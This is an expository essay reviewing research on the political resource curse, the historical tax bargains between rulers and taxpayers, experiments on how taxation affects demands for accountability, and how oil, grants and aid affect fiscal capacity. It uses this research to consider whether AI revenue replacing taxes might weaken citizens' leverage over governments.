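Prichard and colleagues used a new dataset that separates ordinary taxes from non-tax revenue, most of which comes from natural resources. They excluded resource revenue from the tax figures, even when a government had collected it as a tax. Earlier datasets often mixed resource revenue with ordinary taxes.

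Prichard and colleagues tried several statistical methods because earlier disputes had often been about the choice of method. Governments that got more of their revenue from ordinary taxes were more democratic under every method, usually by a significant margin. When the researchers looked at the two kinds of revenue separately, more non-tax revenue consistently went with less democracy, but the evidence that higher taxes went with more democracy was mixed. This makes it harder to attribute the whole resource curse to low taxes. Some of it may come from what rulers do with the rent, such as paying for police or public jobs.

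*Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy* (2018), the published version of this work, calls its results the strongest evidence yet for the resource curse. It attributes the effect mainly to the make-up of government revenue and says it is long-term, so a jump in the oil price does not quickly bring political change. Oil did more harm than other minerals because governments turned more of its value into revenue. This conflicts with Ross's 2001 estimate that other minerals did at least as much harm as oil, but fits Andersen and Ross's explanation well.

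Better revenue figures measure a government's reliance on oil more exactly, but they don't remove Haber and Menaldo's worry, because they don't show whether oil made the government bad. A bad government may let its tax office decay or drive businesses into hiding, and then rely more on oil.

### Changes that never happen

Wiens, Poast and Clark argue in *The Political Resource Curse* that researchers should not expect oil to lower a country's level of democracy, because the theory is that oil makes an autocracy less likely to become a democracy. For example, a ruler with oil money may crush a protest movement that might otherwise have won, without any change in the country's democracy score.

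They tested this on 166 countries, with records going back to 1816. They examined how whether a country was a democracy in a given year depended on whether it had been one the year before and on its resource income as a share of GDP. The data include 121 changes from autocracy to democracy and 72 from democracy to autocracy.

Autocracies that relied more on resources were less likely to become democracies. In a country like Egypt, where resources bring in about 4% of GDP, doubling that share cuts the next year's chance of democracy by an estimated 24%, for example from 5% to 3.8%. The estimated effects are much larger in a country like Saudi Arabia, where the share is about 35%. If that share rises by a tenth and stays there, the chance of democracy ten years later falls by 55%, which would reduce a 5% chance to just over 2%. The 5% is only for illustration, and Saudi Arabia's real chance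 is surely lower.

For democracies, Wiens and colleagues found no effect distinguishable from zero. They explain this by noting that Canada, Norway, Britain and the United States already had institutions that could check a government when oil became an important source of revenue, so voters and parliaments could watch how it spent the money. The finding also supports Prichard and colleagues' conclusion that oil works against democracy rather than stabilising whatever government is in place. If oil stabilised any government, democracies should have become more durable too.

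Wiens and colleagues did not use country fixed effects because a fixed-effects test of whether countries switch between autocracy and democracy has to discard every country that never switches. Those countries offer no before and after to compare. In their data, this would have removed 83 countries, 58 that were autocracies throughout and 25 that were democracies throughout. But the resource curse would produce oil-rich autocracies that never change, so discarding countries like Saudi Arabia would make oil look less harmful than it is.

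To keep these countries, they had to assume that a country's lasting peculiarities are unrelated to its reliance on resources. The study's own check found no sign of a problem with this assumption, but Haber and Menaldo dispute it. The study also measures oil as a share of GDP, which rises when a dictator ruins the rest of the economy. Andersen and Ross avoided this problem by measuring oil per head. The two studies have different weaknesses but agree about autocracies, which makes that result more believable than either study would alone.

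### The Gulf monarchies

In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner argue that researchers have mistaken the history of one region for a general law. They think any curse is found overwhelmingly in the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. These countries had unusual histories before oil, with societies organised around tribes, no class of large landlords and hardly any state until the mid-twentieth century.

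Smith and Waldner also argue that comparisons involving the small Gulf monarchies are subject to survivorship bias, because researchers see only the states that lasted. Without oil, a place like Qatar might never have become a separate country. Similar sheikhdoms that had no oil could be absorbed by larger neighbours, and would then be missing from any list of countries. Researchers can't compare Qatar with the monarchies that disappeared, so they compare it with countries like Portugal. When Smith and Waldner correct for this bias, they find no evidence of a resource curse.

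Elsewhere the record since the early 1980s is mixed. Latin America's oil producers and Indonesia became democracies, while other producers in Southeast Asia remained dictatorships. Most African producers moved some way towards democracy and then stalled or slipped back. Smith and Waldner suggest that oil may have helped some new democracies to survive. The political scientist Thad Dunning, cited by Prichard and colleagues, gives a plausible reason why this could happen in very unequal countries. Rich families there may oppose democracy because they expect the poor majority to tax them heavily, and oil money lets a government spend on the poor without such taxes. Both sides can cite Venezuela. It was a fairly stable democracy for decades, which the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl credited to its oil, but it later became an autocracy while still living on oil.

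Oil can make democratization less likely even though some producers, such as Mexico and Indonesia, have become democracies. If large producers had only a 0.74% chance of becoming democratic each year, some would still do so within a few decades. The concentration of oil-rich autocracies in one region is a more serious problem for the claim. Half a dozen neighbouring monarchies that share a history and often support one another are closer to one independent case than to six.

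However, some of the evidence that Smith and Waldner survey comes from other regions. Nathan Jensen and Leonard Wantchekon compared 46 African countries between 1960 and 1995 and found that the most resource-dependent scored about 1.6 points lower than the least dependent on the 21-point version of the Polity index. The Arabian monarchies can't explain this gap because the comparison included only African countries.

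The gap in Africa opened only after 1990, when the end of the Cold War set off democratic reforms across the continent. By then, most oil governments had controlled their own rent for at least ten years. Before 1990 nearly every African country was an autocracy, with or without resources, so there was little democratic reform for rent to prevent. This suggests a change to Andersen and Ross's account. The ruler's control of rent may be necessary for the curse, but it makes a visible difference only once people elsewhere are winning concessions that oil money lets the ruler refuse.

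### Whether established democracies are immune

Oil income can weaken competition for office without ending democracy. Smith and Waldner describe a study of American states by Ellis Goldberg, Erik Wibbels and Eric Mvukiyehe that uses records going back to the late 1920s. States with more oil and coal income had lower taxes, and their governors won elections by wider margins, even though private companies owned the oil and coal. In Brazil, the rules for sharing offshore oil royalties give some municipalities more money than others almost at random. Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026), in *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, find that this money helps incumbents win re-election where local institutions are weak. Governors and mayors who rarely lose have less reason to fear voters, so people can lose some bargaining power even if elections remain free.

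Israel may be an example of something worse. Companies found large gas fields off its coast in 2009 and 2010, when the country had little experience regulating such an industry. Ariel Paz-Sawicki and Lior Herman interviewed 22 senior officials, regulators and industry figures about what followed, and Paz-Sawicki describes the results in *Can Fossil-Fuel Wealth Weaken Even Strong Democracies?* (2026). At first the state was able to stand up to the companies. In 2011 it doubled the public's share of the profits despite heavy lobbying, and it later limited exports to protect the domestic supply.

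In 2015 Israel's competition commissioner, David Gilo, tried to break up the gas monopoly. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu intervened, and the government adopted a plan that left the monopoly with 90% of the gas. Several regulators who opposed the plan lost their posts. Paz-Sawicki and Herman also identified 32 former public officials who had gone to work for the gas industry, including three former competition commissioners. Owners of the gas had stakes in or business ties with the two leading television channels, and the industry used its advertising to reward friendly media and punish the rest. One interviewee called the 2015 plan the "small crack" that later spread through the civil service. In 2023 the V-Dem Institute, a research group that rates countries' politics, downgraded Israel from a liberal democracy to an electoral democracy.

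Paz-Sawicki and Herman do not claim to have proved that gas caused this. They suggest that it worsened existing trends, at a time when Israel's democracy was also under strain from the occupation of the Palestinian population, rising ultra-nationalism and powerful religious institutions. Even that can't be established from one country, because nobody knows how Israel would have fared without the gas. The case also differs from the usual rent effect, because Israel's government still relied on taxes. Any damage came from the companies' money, which would matter for AI if its owners kept most of the income. Andersen and Ross found that oil did no harm while foreign firms held the rent, but this may be too reassuring, because the Polity scores they used might not capture a regulator giving way to a company.

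Guyana seemed more likely than Israel to suffer because its democracy was fragile and its ethnic divisions were deep when it became rich in oil. Swenson and Schmoll (2026), in *Ballots over Barrels*, find from interviews and political indicators that oil has not driven the country's recent democratic decline. They blame winner-takes-all elections, ethnic polarisation, and major parties with only a limited commitment to democracy. These problems would have threatened Guyana's democracy even without oil.

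The evidence that oil helps autocracies last is much stronger than the evidence that it destroys democracies. Several methods support the first claim for the period since about 1980, although sceptics have shown that much of the support comes from the Gulf. For the second, there is little evidence beyond weaker competition in some elections and a few disputed cases. But hardly any democracy has relied on rent as heavily as Kuwait does. Every country in Wiens and colleagues' most resource-dependent group was an autocracy, so their reassuring result for democracies comes from less dependent countries such as Norway. Timor-Leste depends heavily on oil and has remained a democracy, but one case cannot show how often that would happen. Enough AI revenue would probably make an autocrat harder to remove, but there is almost no precedent for a democracy living on such revenue.

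## Taxation and the demand for a voice

If oil money protects autocrats, one would expect taxes to give people more power over their rulers. Prichard and colleagues found only mixed evidence of this across countries. The idea is much older than the study of oil states and comes from the history of European kings who had to ask their subjects for money to fight wars. That history supports part of step 2 of the argument about AI, but it also shows that paying taxes gave people little power unless they could refuse to pay.

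### Why kings consulted merchants

In early modern Europe, wars became too expensive for rulers to fund from their own land and the sale of offices. They had to tax more people, many of whom could hide their money, move it abroad or fight the collectors. Sending soldiers to collect taxes also cost money, so it was often cheaper to give taxpayers some say over taxes and spending in exchange for paying without a struggle. Political scientists call this exchange a tax bargain.

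The sociologist Charles Tilly gave one of the best-known accounts of this history in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985). He compared rulers to racketeers running a protection business rather than parties to a friendly contract, and argued that they made concessions when ordinary people resisted taxes hard enough.

England is the standard example. In the early seventeenth century, its kings got round Parliament's control of taxation with forced loans, new customs charges and the sale of monopolies. Anger over this contributed to the civil war that began in 1642 and ended in the overthrow of the monarchy. The monarchy returned in 1660 on condition that it accept Parliament's power over revenue and spending. Kings and Parliament soon quarrelled again, and after a second overthrow in 1688, Parliament offered William and Mary the crown on terms that gave Parliament most of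 the real power. Taxpayers then accepted higher taxes, and the government found it easier to borrow.

A ruler with plenty of soldiers might still prefer to bargain. The political scientist Margaret Levi argued in 1988 that force and ideology both bring in taxes, but that a government also depends on what she called quasi-voluntary compliance. People pay without much pressure as long as they think the government responds to them and other people are paying too. A government that loses their trust has to spend more on making them pay. Levi didn't expect everyone to benefit equally, since a ruler can often satisfy a few large taxpayers with favours and ignore the rest.

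Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, argued that citizens get better terms the more easily they can move what they own. Suppose a king wants to collect a 20% tax from merchants with £1,000 in coin and cloth, and from farmers with land worth £1,000. If he doesn't consult the merchants, they hide half their wealth and he collects only £100 from them. If he does, they hide just a tenth and he collects £180. The farmers can hide only 5% of their wealth, so they pay £190 if he doesn't consult them and £200 if he does. Consulting either group costs him £50, because he has to give up a military campaign it dislikes. He therefore gains £30 by consulting the merchants but would lose £40 by consulting the farmers, so the farmers pay more than the merchants and have no say.

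In this example, a group's bargaining power depends on how much more it pays when it consents, which may have little to do with how much it pays in total. Bates and Lien concluded that particular groups of owners can gain control of public policy in this way. They saw in this both the origins of democracy and some of its limits. By the same logic, a government that relied on taxes from AI firms would have the most reason to consult those firms.

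### Heavy taxes and no concessions

Russia's rulers taxed heavily and conceded almost nothing to most of the people who paid. Few Russians had movable wealth, so the state bargained with the landowning nobles instead, as Tilly described in later work. It gave them land and power in return for being able to tax the peasants, who were too poor to resist and could not leave. This revenue paid for a strong central bureaucracy. Russia's rulers needed the peasants' money as much as English kings needed the merchants', but they could take it without consent.

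Step 2 therefore needs a qualification, since a ruler's need for taxes gives people bargaining power only if they can withhold those taxes. Many workers today are more like the peasants than the merchants, because their employers deduct income tax before paying them. Workers can cut the government's revenue by striking or emigrating, but that power comes from their work, and they would have it even if they paid no tax. If AI revenue replaced income tax, these workers might lose less bargaining power than the history of parliaments suggests. Self-employed people and business owners, who can more easily hide income or move it abroad, might lose more.

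Being able to refuse taxes does not guarantee a voice in national government. In medieval France, people resisted and bargained over taxes locally, according to a brief published by SSN, a network of scholars who write about public policy. This limited what the king could collect, but it also kept France from developing a central assembly as effective as the English Parliament. The English crown subdued the great landowners early and drew them into national finance, which gave them a stake in the tax system and in a parliament that could monitor it. French nobles who escaped tax had much less reason to defend such an assembly.

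French local resistance could win an exemption for one province or one class, whereas English taxpayers had a body that could bargain for many of them at once. The lack of such a body may also explain why, as Waterbury observed, harsh taxes in the Middle East led to revolts but not to pressure for democracy. A rural revolt can drive out a tax collector without giving the ruler anyone to negotiate with. Tilly thought the most inclusive bargains came where rulers and owners of capital were about equally strong. In the Italian city-states, merchants were much stronger than rulers. They governed through their own councils, and the central state stayed weak.

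Even the successful bargains gave a voice mainly to the rich at first. There are also few cases, and wars changed much besides taxes in these countries. Historians can show that English taxpayers used their money as leverage, but not how often a government that needed money would have made concessions anyway.

### Paying as a reason to ask for more

The American colonists' quarrel with Britain doesn't fit this account so well. The tax on tea brought in too little for a refusal to pay to bankrupt the British government, which kept the tax partly to assert its right to tax the colonies. But the tax gave people with many other grievances something to organise against, and in 1773 protesters in Boston threw taxed tea overboard. France had a real fiscal crisis, which forced the king in 1789 to summon the Estates General, an assembly that had not met since 1614, but the meeting produced no tax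 bargain. The commoners' representatives used it to press much wider complaints, and soon declared themselves the National Assembly.

Taxation can strengthen people in two ways. A ruler may concede because he needs their taxes, as in England after 1688. People may also demand more because the government taxes them, even if it could easily do without the money. Non-tax revenue clearly weakens a ruler's reason to concede. If such revenue also makes people less demanding, a population living on AI provision might not try to use the power it had left.

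Researchers can't easily experiment with a state's need for revenue, but they can vary who receives a tax demand, or what people hear about public money, and then see who complains to the government.

### Tax collectors in Kananga

Kananga is a city of about a million people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In 2015 the national government split up the country's provinces, and the one governed from Kananga lost a diamond-rich territory. Its revenue fell by 40%, according to its finance minister. The governor turned to the property tax, which almost nobody was paying. Early modern kings were also short of money, but because of wars.

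In *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020), the economist Jonathan Weigel studied a tax campaign in which the provincial government chose at random which neighbourhoods its collectors would visit first. From April to December 2016, the collectors went door to door in those neighbourhoods, wrote a taxpayer number on each house, asked the owner for the tax and printed a receipt for anyone who paid. About 90% of owners owed $2 a year, roughly a typical household's daily earnings. Elsewhere, owners still had to go to the tax ministry to pay. Violence in early 2017 kept Weigel's interviewers out of one district, which left 356 neighbourhoods to compare.

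In the neighbourhoods that collectors visited, 11.6% of owners paid the tax, compared with 0.1% in those they did not visit. Most people who met a collector therefore still avoided paying, and the government rarely punished them. The tax came to almost 5% of the province's revenue.

The government had cancelled elections, so Weigel measured political participation in other ways. His interviewers gave 2,913 property owners a form for evaluating the provincial government anonymously, which they could leave in a locked box in the city centre. The government also invited 1,934 of these owners to public meetings with the finance minister and the head of the tax ministry. Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income in motorcycle fares and lost time.

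| Owners who | Without collectors | Increase with collectors |
|---|---|---|
| Attended a meeting | 17% | 4.5 points |
| Submitted a form | 9.9% | 2.4 points |
| Did either | 16% | 5.0 points |
| Did both | 3.5% | 2.7 points |

The 5-point increase in the share who did either is about 31% of the starting level. Given the margin of error, the increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 8 points, so the effect is probably real but might be fairly small. Weigel measured it an average of eight months after the collectors' visits, and it showed no sign of fading.

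Many comments at the meetings sounded like bargaining. About a third explicitly linked paying tax to better government, such as road repairs or an explanation of where the money went. People in taxed neighbourhoods also assigned more responsibility for public services to the provincial government. They thought it collected more revenue and that officials stole less of it.

The effect did not seem to depend on paying. In the taxed neighbourhoods, 86% of participants had not paid the tax, but this was close to the rate among all owners there (about 88%), so it is not evidence that participants were withholding payment until the government improved. Weigel found that households with a taxpayer number were about 4 percentage points more likely to participate than households the collectors had missed. Among households with a number, payers and non-payers participated at similar rates, though with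 so few payers the difference could be several points either way.

Weigel thinks bargaining explains the results best, though he counts the participation of people who had already paid as evidence against pure bargaining, because they had given up the money they could have withheld. But the tax was annual, so they could still refuse to pay the next year, which weakens this objection. The campaign may also have persuaded people that the government was becoming more capable, and so more worth lobbying. That would explain why the effect was larger where people had seen less of the state before. However, people living across the street from a taxed neighbourhood, who could have seen the collectors at work, did not participate more.

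The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. It covers one city and the first serious attempt to tax most of its residents, when a collector's visit was still a novelty. People in taxed neighbourhoods didn't report more general interest in politics, and they reported less contact with local chiefs, so some may have moved their complaints from the chiefs to the government. Weigel has good evidence that a tax demand makes people ask more of the government, but he did not measure whether the government did anything they asked for.

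### Petitions in Ghana and Uganda

A much larger pair of experiments found no sign that people care more about tax money than about oil or aid. De la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues (2018), in *On Revenues and Accountability*, interviewed 3,186 people in Uganda in 2014 and 3,653 in Ghana in 2015. The samples were nationally representative, except for extra interviews near the oil fields. Interviewers told everyone that a large sum was coming in the next few years, at least 5 trillion shillings in Uganda or 2.1 billion cedis in Ghana. They told each person, at random, either that the government would get the money from oil, aid or taxes on wages and purchases, or that foreign governments would give it to charities and other non-governmental organisations (NGOs).

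People could then sign a petition, anonymously or by name, for an independent agency to track the money. They could text their member of parliament about it, or donate some of their payment for the interview to groups that monitor the government. The payment was worth about $2.40 in Ghana and 40 cents in Uganda.

About 62% of participants in Ghana signed and 48% donated, compared with 59% and 58% in Uganda. People who had heard about taxes were no more likely to act than those who had heard about oil or aid. They also didn't expect politicians to steal less of the tax money or spend more of it on the public. The estimates were precise enough to make a large difference unlikely. The researchers put similar questions to about 500 current and former members of parliament, who didn't treat tax money differently either.

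Ugandans did expect less theft and show more willingness to act when the money was going to NGOs, which suggests that they had listened to the statement and cared who would control the money. *Foreign Aid, Oil Revenues, and Political Accountability*, based on six experiments in the same two countries, compared aid directly with oil and found no difference.

About 30% of participants couldn't later say where they had been told the money would come from, and forgetting was more common when the source was taxes. The main results exclude these people, so chance alone no longer decided who was in each group. Remembering a tax may take more attention than remembering oil, and the researchers argue that this should have exaggerated any effect of taxes, since the most attentive people remained in the tax group. The conclusion was the same when they included everyone and when they looked separately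 at groups such as income-tax payers and opposition supporters.

Ghanaians and Ugandans wanted to monitor oil money as much as their own taxes, which makes it less likely that oil helps autocrats mainly by making people indifferent to how their rulers spend. Patronage and paid repression may therefore matter more. But both countries rely on taxes as well as oil and aid, and people in a country like Kuwait, who have hardly any experience of taxes, might behave differently.

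### A tax demand and a sentence about taxes

The results from Kananga and from Ghana and Uganda could both be right, because the studies tested different things. Weigel compared people who had received a tax demand with people who hadn't. In Ghana and Uganda, nearly everybody already paid taxes on what they bought, and the interviewers changed only which public money people had in mind, without taking any money from them. Having to find $2 for a collector may make someone angry about the state of the road, even if hearing that taxes will raise 5 trillion shillings may only make them think that politicians will steal it.

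The political scientist Lucy Martin uses loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, to explain why actually paying tax could make people more likely to complain when officials steal. Suppose losses count double, and an official steals 200 shillings that should have gone to a villager. If she has paid 500 shillings in tax, the money would have made up part of her loss, so the theft feels as bad to her as missing a bonus of 400. If she has paid nothing, the money would have been a bonus, so the theft feels only as bad as missing 200. If complaining takes effort worth 300 shillings to her, she complains only if she has paid tax.

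Political scientist Laura Paler's experiment in Indonesia, published in 2013, also suggests that taxation makes people more willing to monitor a government and act against it. De la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues point out that Paler and Martin both simulated a tax payment, which de la Cuesta's team did not do in its own interviews.

But loss aversion doesn't explain the results in Kananga very well. If losing money made people participate, those who had paid should have participated more than their neighbours who hadn't, and Weigel found no sign of this. Perhaps people were reacting to a payment they expected to make. Receiving the demand may also matter more than paying, since people learn from it that the government wants something they can refuse.

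Another difference is that the Kananga tax was hard to miss. *Do Indirect Taxes Bite?* (De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes direct taxes, such as income and property tax, from indirect taxes, which sellers collect as part of the price. People notice a new sales tax, and value-added tax (VAT, a sales tax that firms pass on at each stage of production) caused large protests when Ghana introduced it. After a while people get used to the price, whereas an income or property tax bill reminds them each year that the government is taking their money.

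To test this, the researchers ran a game with 1,152 volunteers in Kampala, Uganda's capital. In the taxed versions, a player acting as a citizen earned 1,500 shillings for a small task, spent 500 on something like soap or rice, and paid 500 in tax. The researchers doubled the tax to make a fund of 1,000 shillings, which another player, the leader, divided between the two of them. The citizen could pay 100 shillings to fine a greedy leader 400. In the version without tax, the citizen earned 1,000 shillings and made the same kind of purchase, but the fund came from outside. Every citizen therefore had 500 shillings left from their earnings when deciding whether to fine the leader, so only their feelings about the money could make them act differently.

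Citizens demanded less from the leader when the fund was a windfall than under any kind of tax. They demanded about 27 shillings more when the researchers kept reminding them of the sales tax than when the researchers mentioned it only in training. A visible sales tax raised demands about as much as a direct tax, which supports the idea that visibility matters more than the type of tax. However, the effect is small relative to the fund of 1,000 shillings, and a game that lasts an afternoon can't show what happens after years of paying VAT.

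The study also compared 195 countries between 1980 and 2018, controlling for lasting differences between them. When a country raised direct taxes by 5% of GDP, its corruption score was about 2.4% lower the next year. After a similar rise in indirect taxes, the score was only 0.24% lower. The difference held up across 3,003 versions of the test. But a government that becomes more honest may find it easier to collect income tax, so the comparison can't show that direct taxes made governments more honest.

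Things other than visible taxation could also make people feel that public money is theirs. *Oil and aid revenue produce equal demands for accountability as taxes* (2019), the published version of the experiments in Ghana and Uganda, suggests that hidden taxes and a strong sense of owning all public revenue both reduced the differences in demands for accountability between taxes and oil or aid. A Ghanaian may think the country's oil belongs to its people even though she has never paid for it. *Owning It* (Milner, de la Cuesta and colleagues, 2022) studied this sense of ownership for oil, aid and taxes. In the Kampala game, citizens felt somewhat more ownership of the fund when the tax was visible, though that difference could be due to chance.

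A sense of ownership matters for AI provision because people can have it without paying taxes. If people regarded AI revenue as theirs, perhaps because the systems learned from their work or because the law gave everyone a share, they might go on demanding an honest account of it. They would not regain the power to withhold a tax, so they would have to press their demands in some other way, such as through elections or strikes.

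Governments may already be choosing taxes that people are less likely to notice. Weigel points out that a visible property tax serves a ruler poorly, because everyone who receives a bill may start asking more of the government, while only a few pay. A tax included in prices raises money while prompting fewer demands. Since 1980, indirect taxes have grown worldwide by more than 3% of GDP and direct taxes by only 0.6%, according to de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues. In their survey, only 7.5% of Ugandans said they paid income tax. About 44% of Americans pay none. If AI revenue replaced a sales tax, many people would notice only that prices had fallen, but the government would no longer collect more revenue when people had more to spend.

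## Foreign aid, local windfalls and the machinery of government

A government with enough AI revenue could abolish its income tax with a single law. If that revenue later failed, restoring the tax would take more than a new law, because officials would have to work out who owed what and get them to pay. A state's ability to do this is called fiscal capacity. It is only one part of a country's institutions, but researchers can measure it more easily than the fairness of courts or the honesty of ministries. This makes it one of the better tests of whether institutions decay when a government has income from sources other than tax.

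### How an unused tax office decays

Suppose a city stops collecting its property tax but keeps its register of 100,000 properties. If building work, sales and inheritance make 5% of the still-correct entries wrong each year, about 60,000 are correct after ten years and 36,000 after twenty. Meanwhile the inspectors retire, and new judges never learn how to hear tax appeals. The city could pay surveyors to redo the register in a year or two. Persuading people to pay the tax would probably take longer, because few pay willingly when hardly anyone else does. In Kananga, most owners did not pay even when collectors came to the door.

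*Tax Me, But Spend Wisely?* (Gadenne, 2016) reports that many Brazilian town halls have out-of-date tax registers and staff with little institutional memory. Some officials openly admit that they never pursue unpaid tax. These towns get most of their money from the federal and state governments, but that money may not have damaged their tax offices, since many of them may never have had good ones.

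### Oil and taxes in 62 developing countries

A government that expects years of oil money has less reason to pay for tax inspectors now, since royalties from a few companies are much easier to collect than income tax from millions of people. Masi, Savoia and Sen (2024), in *Is there a fiscal resource curse?*, tested whether this weakens fiscal capacity in 62 developing countries between 1995 and 2015. They measured it by the share of ordinary tax revenue that came from taxes on income, profits and capital gains, because these are among the hardest taxes to collect. That share averaged 30%.

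Using country fixed effects, Masi and colleagues found that growing resource wealth weakened the tax system only where resources were concentrated and the ruler faced hardly any limits. They scored limits on the ruler's power from 0 to 6. At a score of 0, each extra percentage point of national wealth in oil, gas, coal or minerals lowered the income-tax share by about 0.61 points, so a three-point rise would cut the share from 30% to about 28%. The effect was smaller and less certain at a score of 1, and from 2 upwards they could not distinguish it from zero. Farmland and forests, which are harder for a ruler to seize, had no such effect at any score.

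Masi and colleagues conclude that limits on the ruler can neutralise the harm. A parliament or an independent auditor can object when a government neglects its tax office and stop it from spending the oil money on cronies. The data clearly support a difference in harm between constrained and unconstrained rulers, but they don't show that constrained governments escape it entirely. At a score of 4, about the average, the margin of error still allows for a harm of almost 0.5 points. Few governments scored 0 or 1, so the estimate for unconstrained rulers depends on a small number of countries.

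Nigeria was one of these countries for much of the late twentieth century. Oil's share of its public revenue rose from 7% in 1965 to 82% in 1974, and its military rulers spent much of the money on patronage. Indonesia also became heavily dependent on oil in the 1970s, under the dictator Soeharto. He faced few legal limits, but he left economic policy to technocrats and let investors move their money abroad, so he had a reason not to frighten them. Indonesia's ordinary taxes rose from about 5% of GDP in 1990 to 10% in 2015, while Nigeria's rose only from about 3% to 4% between the early 1990s and 2010.

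Masi and colleagues studied the oil price boom that began in 2002 by comparing each country with a weighted mix of others. They estimated that Nigeria's ordinary taxes would have been about 2.5% of GDP higher without the boom, and found no effect in Indonesia. Nigeria had returned to civilian rule by 2002, so if weak limits on its military rulers explain the difference, the effect must have come through the tax offices and courts those rulers left behind.

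### Oil money in Brazilian and Colombian towns

Brazil pays oil royalties to coastal towns according to which offshore fields they face, so researchers can compare towns within one country. The rigs are far out at sea and buy almost nothing from these towns, so oil affects the towns mainly through their local governments' budgets.

Caselli and Michaels (2013), in *Do oil windfalls improve living standards?*, compared 31 Brazilian coastal areas that had offshore oil with 156 that had none. For each extra real of oil revenue, town halls reported spending 18 cents more on housing and urban development, 14 on education, 13 on transport and 10 on health. Residents saw little benefit from this reported spending. Rubbish collection improved, but paved roads and housing did not, and average household income didn't rise. An extra million reais in 2000 was associated with about three more teachers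 and two more classrooms by 2005, but this result disappeared when Caselli and Michaels looked at changes over time.

They suspect that officials stole much of the missing money. In 2008, prosecutors accused senior officials in Campos dos Goytacazes, the largest oil producer, of diverting the equivalent of $140 million. Residents would have struggled to notice, since 66% of those surveyed in 2004 underestimated the town's oil income. Local taxes fell by only about 3.5 cents per extra real, which could be chance. So these towns kept collecting taxes much as before, but spent the new money badly.

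A town that already collects tax well may be better protected from the political effects of a windfall. Bhavnani and colleagues found that royalties help mayors win re-election where institutions are weak. They measured institutions by how much tax each town collected in 2000, before most of the windfall. In towns with low tax collection, a large rise in royalties increased the mayor's chance of re-election by about 6.5 percentage points, compared with an average chance of about 30%. In towns with high collection, it made no clear difference. A good tax office can't by itself stop a mayor from buying votes, but towns that have one also tend to have more citizens' councils overseeing the mayor.

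The economist Luis Martínez compared oil royalties with property tax in Colombia. According to Gadenne, Martínez found that public services improved when towns collected more tax. This supports the idea that the source of money matters as well as the amount, though towns that collect more tax may already be better run.

### What officials think about oil money

Institutions could also decay because officials stop caring about the public. In *Do Bureaucrats Contribute to the Resource Curse?*, Sigman, Harris and colleagues tested this in 2017 with 1,641 central government employees in Ghana and 1,537 in Uganda. They told a randomly chosen group that oil would bring ministries at least $500 million more over the next few years, while taxes would probably stay the same. Then they asked whether overworked officials may delay answering taxpayers, whether governments may favour districts that elected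 them, and whether an official may divert public money to treat a critically ill relative.

Hearing about oil made almost no difference except in Ghana, where 69% of officials who heard about it strongly disagreed that they could keep taxpayers waiting, compared with 74% of those who heard nothing. The change was concentrated among badly paid officials without political connections, although the theory predicted that it would be largest among supporters of the ruling party, who could expect a share of the money. Sigman and colleagues suggest that these badly paid officials resented a windfall they would never share, but came up with this explanation after seeing the results.

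One message can't reproduce the effect of twenty years in a ministry funded by oil, and officials may act worse than they admit in a survey. Still, the result counts against the idea that news of oil money quickly corrupts a whole civil service. If institutions decay, it may be because rulers stop hiring, paying and supervising good officials, even though the officials' own values change little.

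### Grants to towns as a small version of aid

Unlike oil, foreign aid depends on a decision by another government or an international body. Donors do not allocate aid to countries at random, but Brazil's federal grants to its towns come fairly close to random allocation. The grants depend on population and jump at fixed thresholds, such as 10,189 inhabitants, so a town just above a threshold should get more money than an otherwise similar town just below it.

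Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues (2012), in *The Political Resource Curse*, a different work from the one by Wiens and colleagues with the same title, compared such towns. They combined the grants with the results of federal audits, for which the government picks towns by public lottery. A 10% larger grant had these effects:

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Auditors find corruption, broadly defined | 4.7 points more likely |
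| Auditors find severe corruption | 7.3 points more likely |
| Mayor's opponents with a college degree | 2.7 points fewer |
| Mayor wins re-election | 4 points more likely |

Voters see the services a mayor provides but not what the mayor steals. If a mayor steals 500,000 reais from a budget of 5 million, services shrink by a tenth, and voters may decide that the mayor is incompetent. If the budget is 10 million, the same theft reduces services by only a twentieth. Brollo and colleagues argue that mayors therefore steal more as budgets grow. Office also becomes more attractive to people who want to steal, particularly those without a good career to lose. Incumbents then face weaker opponents, which lets them steal even more and keep their jobs.

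The change in candidates matters for institutions because it could outlast the grant. Voters can replace a corrupt official at the next election only if a better candidate runs. Larger grants may still improve services even as government gets worse. Brollo and colleagues cite work by Stephan Litschig, who found that the same kind of grant increased school spending and literacy in an earlier period.

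Gadenne asked whether towns spend tax money better than they spend grants. Since 1997 Brazil's national development bank has offered towns cheap loans to modernise their tax offices, for example by buying computers and training staff. Towns chose when to apply, but delays at the bank affected when they could start, so Gadenne could compare towns that started at different times. Five years after a town joined, each real invested raised annual tax revenue by about one real. The town's school infrastructure grew by 4 to 5% and improved in quality, while an equal increase in federal grants had no effect on schools. The difference between taxes and grants was smaller in towns with a local radio station, perhaps because residents there also knew about the grants.

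A newer study, *Is it effective or not?* (Nishida and Sakurai, 2025), casts doubt on this. It compared towns that received the loans with towns that applied but did not receive them, which are probably more alike than participants and non-participants in general. Using a newer statistical method designed for programmes that places join at different times, it found no significant rise in tax revenue. If this result is right, tax money can't explain why the schools improved, and Gadenne may have been observing towns that were becoming better run for other reasons. The evidence that grants encourage corruption is therefore stronger than the evidence that taxes would have been spent well.

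### The case against foreign aid

Critics of aid argue that it can weaken a government even when donors mean well and nobody steals the money. Suppose a finance minister needs another $100 million. Taxing shopkeepers would mean hiring inspectors, fighting appeals and making enemies before the next election, whereas a grant takes a few months of negotiation. A minister who chooses the grant every year never builds the tax office, which is the same rent effect that oil produces.

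Donors also compete with governments for scarce staff. If a health ministry pays an accountant $400 a month and a donor's project pays $2,000, the best accountants will leave. Those who remain have to serve the donors as well as the public. If thirty donors each want a quarterly report, the ministry has to write 120 a year, often in different formats. This weakens the ministry even if the ruler wants it to be strong. Oil companies hire some skilled people too, but they don't usually run parallel clinics and schools. AI systems would be more likely to make the accountants unnecessary than to draw them into other jobs.

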